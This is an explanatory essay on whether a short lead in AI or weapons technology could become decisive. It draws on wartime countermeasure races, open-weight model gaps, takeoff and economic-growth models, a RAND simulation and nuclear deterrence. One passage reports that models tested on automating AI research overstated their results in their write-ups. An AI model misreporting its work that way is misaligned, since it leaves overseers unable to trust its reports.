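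Having a system's successor ready before the enemy counters it also softens the dilemma. Britain's Oboe system guided bombers with radio signals from England and went largely unanswered for about a year. In January 1944 the Germans shot down an aircraft carrying it. Within a week they were jamming the signals, and the hit rate fell from 90% to less than 25%. But the British had expected this and immediately switched to versions on other wavelengths. They kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which fooled the Germans for more than six months.

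An army that develops weapons by testing them in combat has more trouble surprising its enemy. Britain first used Window, its radar-jamming foil, with hundreds of bombers at once. By contrast, Ukraine found Russia's first fibre-optic drone five months before Russia used such drones at scale, and its first jet-powered Geran a year before the mass attacks. Frequent combat trials help engineers improve a weapon, but every trial that leaves wreckage also gives the enemy a sample. Faster iteration can therefore speed up copying as well as invention.

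### Does AI make copying faster?

General-purpose AI models spread much faster than most weapons. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a foreign army can run and modify it without the developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These are clock-time leads, meaning the time open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

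The size of the gap depends on the task. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. A developer can also hold back part of a model's ability. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it.

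CSIS finds that Russia already builds government and military applications on the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models instead of developing large models from scratch.

An army whose models lag by three months can still field a new capability first if it adopts models faster. Suppose the leader's army takes 180 days to put a new closed model into service, while the follower's army needs 30 days once an equivalent open model appears. With Raschka's gap of 93 days between the two models, the follower has the capability after 123 days, almost two months before the leader. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release, which Dotterrer sees as recognition that the speed of adoption now matters more than who makes the discovery.

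AI can also help a follower learn from the leader's updates. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A fix reveals what was wrong with the old version, so anyone who can read it quickly can attack users who have not yet updated. An army that sends new software to one brigade first would face a similar risk if the enemy captured a copy it could read.

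Other parts of an AI lead are harder to copy. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the real frontier is more than three months ahead. Large models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that many parameters would fill the memory of about 20 advanced AI chips with 141 gigabytes each, and running the model would take more. Russia can download such a model, but CSIS describes its access to advanced computing as limited.

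Combat data is harder still to obtain, because Ukraine keeps its footage on secure platforms and screens the companies that use it. A follower can collect its own data only by flying its own missions, and its pictures will show different targets. The trained model inside a drone is easier to steal, since every drone that crashes behind enemy lines carries a copy. If the model is encrypted, the enemy learns much less. When Ukrainian specialists examined Russia's V2U drone, they found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no equipment for an operator to control the drone. They concluded that it could probably choose targets by itself, but building a drone that chooses equally well would also require the trained model or the data to train one.

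AI may speed up the copying of general techniques but slow the copying of particular weapons. A drone whose advantage comes from a public model and a commercial processor could lose its lead within months. The lead could last longer if it comes from millions of labelled combat images, unless the enemy captures the model in readable form or finds a decoy that fools it.

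## Could AI that speeds up research turn a short lead into a decisive one?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. At the front in Ukraine, three months is long enough for one side to redesign a radio more than once and for the other to respond. Some writers on AI expect a three-month lead to matter far more once AI systems do most of the research. If decades of progress then fit into a few months, an army three months behind could face weapons a generation newer than its own.

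The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. Such systems could invent new kinds of weapons as well as improve existing ones. They could also improve AI itself, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. This feedback, often called an intelligence explosion, could produce a compounding lead.

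### Thirty years of progress in a few months

The best-known estimate of how long a lead must be to become decisive comes from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). It argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if the arrival of advanced AI resembles the industrial revolution but happens 10 to 100 times faster, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted. Many people had concluded from such predictions that no single project would ever dominate, because progress would be gradual and many rivals would share in it.

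Kokotajlo answered that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten every army of 1910 combined. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a 0.3-year lead (less than four months) when it is 100 times faster.

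A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads. Spies and leaks would narrow the gap, but Kokotajlo expected them to speed up much less than research, because people would still be running the companies and governments involved. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

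Kokotajlo's later correction, which separated idea leads from clock-time leads, weakened the case that secrecy would make such a lead grow. It did not settle how long a lead has to be. The 2019 essay mistakenly equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for six months to be worth 30 years, and almost 120 times faster for the three-month gap between open and closed models to be worth the same.

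Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a short lead in AI could be decisive. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. At ten times the normal speed, a one-year lead would be worth only ten years, so matching the coalition's lead with a single year would require faster progress. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI improves explosively.

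Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argue that other states could not accept the prospect that one country might dominate, or might lose control of its AI, so they would need new security arrangements to prevent either outcome. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), summarises their argument this way.

### Was a 30-year lead ever enough?

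Kokotajlo asserts his historical premise without testing it, and says he is not a historian. The naval evidence is its best support. He notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad Virginia destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon, and their guns did little damage to its armour.

The next morning a Union ironclad, the Monitor, fought the Virginia to a draw. The Union had known the Virginia was under construction and had hurried to build its own ironclad, so an advantage that would have been overwhelming against the navy of 1832 lasted one day. Kokotajlo was asking what would happen if a rival really were 30 years behind, so the battle doesn't contradict him, but it does show how hard it was to get that far ahead of a competent enemy.

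The military advantage of a thirty-year lead also varied by period. The sailing battleships of 1845 had a much smaller advantage over those of 1815 than the steam-powered ironclads of 1880 had over the fleets of 1850. So "ten times faster than the industrial revolution" could mean quite different things depending on the decades chosen.

The Gulf War is a weaker test than it appears from the casualty figures. Coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and coalition crews were much better trained. The coalition also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought insurgents for years. In the typical province that Johnson and colleagues studied, those insurgents became more dangerous over time. A country with better technology can destroy an enemy's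 army quickly without gaining control of the enemy's territory, and Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires control of the whole world.

Colonial conquest fits the premise better, since a few industrial powers took over much of Africa and Asia. Even there, the spread of modern weapons could save the weaker side. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, partly with modern rifles and artillery it had bought from Europe.

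A more serious difficulty is that the historical comparisons involve weapons that armies already had. If Germany's forces of 1939 had appeared in 1910, they would have brought thousands of finished tanks and aircraft. A research lead produces designs first. Suppose AI makes research 100 times faster but arms production only three times faster. In 0.3 years, researchers would make 30 years of progress, while factories would complete about 11 months of normal production. The leader would have designs for far more advanced weapons but could have built very few of them. Christiano's prediction avoids this problem only if factories speed up about as much as laboratories.

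### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson examines whether the leader in AI could do this.

Under ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. An economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Davidson argues that AGI could change this because an economy could turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and that labour would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy grew. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

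Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts at 1, the follower at 0.8, and k is 0.1 a year. The leader initially grows 10% a year and the follower 8%.

| | Start | After 5 years | After 9 years |
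|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Follower's output | 0.8 | 1.33 | 2.86 |
| Leader's output divided by follower's | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Time by which the follower trails | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The follower goes through the same stages as the leader, always two and a half years later. That delay matters increasingly because the leader's growth keeps speeding up. The leader's output doubles in the first five years, again in the next two and a half, and again in the 15 months after that. At ten years the formula gives infinite output, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. Davidson's argument needs only a period in which output doubles every couple of years or faster.

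Trade complicates the argument because, if countries trade freely, what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but it would reach about 73% if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

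But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, and a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Davidson replies that the leader could separate its economy gradually, or use its position to negotiate better terms. A country whose economy doubles every year would also recover from such a loss in less than two years.

Davidson is more convinced by the objection that technology diffuses. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, as China and Japan did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Customers can train their own models on the answers of an AI system they pay to use, and buyers can take a robot apart to see how it works. In the example above, if copying cut the follower's delay from two and a half years to six months, the leader would be only 1.5 times as large as the follower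 after nine years, instead of 3.5 times.

The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by helping, for example, German factories build robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends its controls on chip exports. Its members might hesitate, since a majority of them could later cut off the rest in the same way.

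### RAND's simulation

Davidson's formula shows what happens if growth feeds on itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which the American research institute RAND published in February, explores how often growth might do so. It models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in the hardware available to run it. In this model, AI can replace human workers completely.

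The equation for the technology gap resembles the gap equation for weapons:

x′ = φ + λx + βz

Here x is the technology gap and x′ is its yearly change. The leader's head start, φ, lasts for a set period and then fades. The rate λ combines feedback and diffusion, much as r − d did for weapons. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks unless something else widens it, and if λ is positive, the gap adds to its own growth. Finally, z is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI, and β measures how much the leader learns from wider use.

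Two more equations complete the loop. Better technology leads to wider use, though a shortage of hardware can limit this. Wider use brings in more income, some of which pays for more hardware. A leader can therefore widen its lead even if λ is negative, because it learns from using AI or can afford to build more data centres.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations, covering four lengths of head start and either fast or slow investment, and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If both blocs start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

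| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Sytsma's online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, rounds these results to between 40% and 60%. In its results, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years when AI improves itself, though some cases take only three, and about 14.5 years when the leader pulls ahead through other feedback. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of all runs. In other runs, they were still diverging after 20 years but had not reached a hundredfold gap, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

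Extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps by only 16 to 20 percentage points. In this model, even a short lead often becomes enormous if λ is positive, but most leads do not if λ is negative.

The headline figure of 40–60% depends mostly on how often the study assumed that a technology gap would reinforce itself, which happens when λ is positive. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs, or five eighths, had a positive value. Nearly four in five of these (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 (82) of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative value. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely such a gap is in the real world.

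The rates also stay constant for all 20 years. In weapons development, feedback would probably weaken once cycles could not get much shorter, and AI research may have similar limits. If λ fell as the gap grew, the model would produce fewer hundredfold gaps.

### Stopping the leader

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make when the leader became five times as rich. The stronger one slowed the leader's research and hardware growth, for example by restricting access to chips and supply chains. The milder one used technical standards and purchasing rules to limit where the leader could sell its AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented.

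| Response | When AI improved itself | When other feedback drove the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Slow research and hardware, weak version | 3% | 30% |
| Slow research and hardware, medium version | 6% | 68% |
| Slow research and hardware, strong version | 12% | 93% |
| Limit markets, weak version | 0.3% | 10% |
| Limit markets, strong version | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped most against self-improving AI. The strong package prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when the follower used it early, twice as many as when the follower waited for a fivefold gap. Against the other kinds of feedback, the strong package still worked well when used later, but the weaker versions lost more of their effect. The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

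To carry out the stronger package, a follower would also need some control over the leader's supplies. The United States currently leads in AI and restricts the chips that China can buy, so the leader is the country best placed to use such measures.

Sytsma warns that the simulation measures income, not military power, and it also leaves out alliances and other countries. The war in Ukraine shows how far income and military success can diverge. Russia's economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's before the full-scale invasion, well past the fivefold gap at which the simulated follower responds, yet Russia holds only about 19% of the country. Ukraine had help from much richer allies, which a model with only two blocs cannot include.

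### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Sytsma's upper limit for λ rests on an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma used four times, which adds three times the present rate of progress. AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, or about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress would count towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after rivals copied its advances. Multiplying 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.5. If only an eighth remained, the limit would be about 0.26.

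This scenario describes a future in which AI has taken over the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether current models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

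A model that cannot invent a method alone can still speed up human researchers by writing their code and running their experiments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

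These findings are compatible, because Epoch AI tested invention without human help, while the forecasters judged how fast a whole laboratory was moving. Neither gives an estimate of how much AI would speed up weapons research. AI researchers can try an idea on a computer, but a new missile or submarine sensor also needs materials, workshops and trials. Even a sixfold increase in AI software progress would be less than the tenfold increase in overall progress at the low end of Kokotajlo's range.

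Opinions on AI's value to science in general differ widely. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who aims to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold speed-up. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers would then keep those theories longer.

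### Factories and nuclear weapons

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give its owner a sudden military advantage. If an AI system found a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, somebody would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details, and the army would have to learn to use the drones. These slow steps already limit much smaller changes in Ukraine. Fearon therefore suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to the country that used AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient.

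Aschenbrenner expects this, with robots building more robot factories until the leader has billions of drones. How soon this would matter depends on how fast the factories multiply. Factories that start at 1% of a country's arms production would take almost seven years to match that production if their output doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible eventually. However, today's industry would have to build the first robot factories.

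Fearon puts more weight on nuclear weapons. A country with a few nuclear missiles that can survive an attack can destroy some of the attacker's cities, even if its army is far weaker. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome this deterrent, a country with AGI would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence.

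Destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once is very hard because so many things have to go right. If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. Raising the chance to 99.9% would still leave nearly a 10% risk that at least one survives. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy, so it would have little basis for trusting such percentages. The defender could also add decoys, move its launchers or hide weapons in places the attacker had not thought of.

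Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would overcome these problems. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon does not rule out great improvements in any of these technologies. But the defender needs only a few weapons to get through and could deliver them in other ways, including by smuggling them into the attacker's country.

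Submarines are the hardest case for Fearon's argument because their safety depends on staying hidden. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so the following decade would bring a century of progress at today's pace. By 2040, before the US Navy had deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines, sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected when those submarines retire.

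One possible route is a better magnetic sensor. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. Superconductors work only at low temperatures, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI could help researchers find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and a navy could then spread large numbers of sensors across the ocean. The paper, published in February 2026, reported promising research but no confirmed breakthrough.

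A nuclear power that saw such sensors coming could move its missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow, according to a suggestion Fearon passes on. It could also rely more on mobile launchers and bombers. These countermeasures would probably be ready if sensing improved over ten years, but perhaps not if it improved over ten months. Faster research therefore weakens Fearon's argument somewhat, although the attacker would also need time to build and place the sensors.

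Nuclear deterrence does little for countries such as Ukraine that have neither nuclear weapons nor the protection of a nuclear ally. Fearon accepts that an early lead in battlefield AI could help a country take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A short lead could therefore decide a particular war without bringing the winner close to world domination. Fearon guesses that once both sides have the technology, it will favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

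### When the weaker side might attack

A country that expects to fall permanently behind a rival may attack before that happens. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that leads in AI and a weaker rival that can either attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If AI's benefits appear gradually, waiting is safer because the rival has time to respond and may never suffer an unacceptable loss. If a small improvement could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, the rival has a much stronger reason to attack first.

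In an invented example, the weaker side would lose 20 units through retaliation and lost trade if it attacked the leader's data centres, and 100 units if it fell permanently behind. If it sees a 10% chance of falling behind, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it should wait. At a 30% chance, the expected loss is 30, and attacking looks better, provided the attack is sure to work. The leader can change this calculation by making its projects harder to destroy or by reducing what the weaker side would lose by falling behind.

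In military planning, a modest increase in computing power can produce a sudden gain. Some moves look good until several steps later, so a country whose AI can predict only six moves ahead may fall into a trap that closes on the seventh. Predicting one more move would reveal the trap, and an opponent with that ability can gain a whole set of new options.

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. A government might attack to prevent an advantage that would never have appeared. Besides bombing data centres, it could hack models, sabotage power supplies or threaten researchers, perhaps hoping to keep its role secret. Threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but attacks small enough to hide may achieve little.

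China might also prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. This strategy would be a much larger version of what an army does when it adopts a three-month-old model sooner than the country that developed it.

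Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to achieving it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening each other in this way and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. MAIM also requires governments to recognise a dangerous project in time, which would be difficult if the crucial improvement came suddenly inside a data centre.

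In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so reaching AGI quickly and openly could make miscalculation less likely. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Their views depend partly on how open the race would be, since a fast race run in secret would bring both uncertainty about rivals and neglect of safety.

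### Preparing to come second

A country that reaches AGI first could also be slowed by its own mistakes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's success depends on the benefit left over after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose two countries each gain 10 units of benefit a year from advanced AI, but the follower starts a year later. If the leader loses four units a year to accidents and the follower loses only two, the leader keeps six a year and the follower eight, so the follower catches up four years after the leader began. If the leader's benefits grew with its lead, as in Sytsma's runaway cases, the follower's better safety might not be enough to close the gap.

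In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States not to stake its security on being first. They consider it dangerous to expect an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, because that expectation drives an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand a period when a rival was ahead. It would not try to win the race or slow it down.

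Such preparations cost money before anyone knows whether they will be needed. In the RAND collection, Mueller acknowledges that guarding laboratories, duplicating data centres and tightening security could also slow a country's own AI research. The more a government believes that the first to reach AGI will win everything, the less willing it will be to accept that delay.
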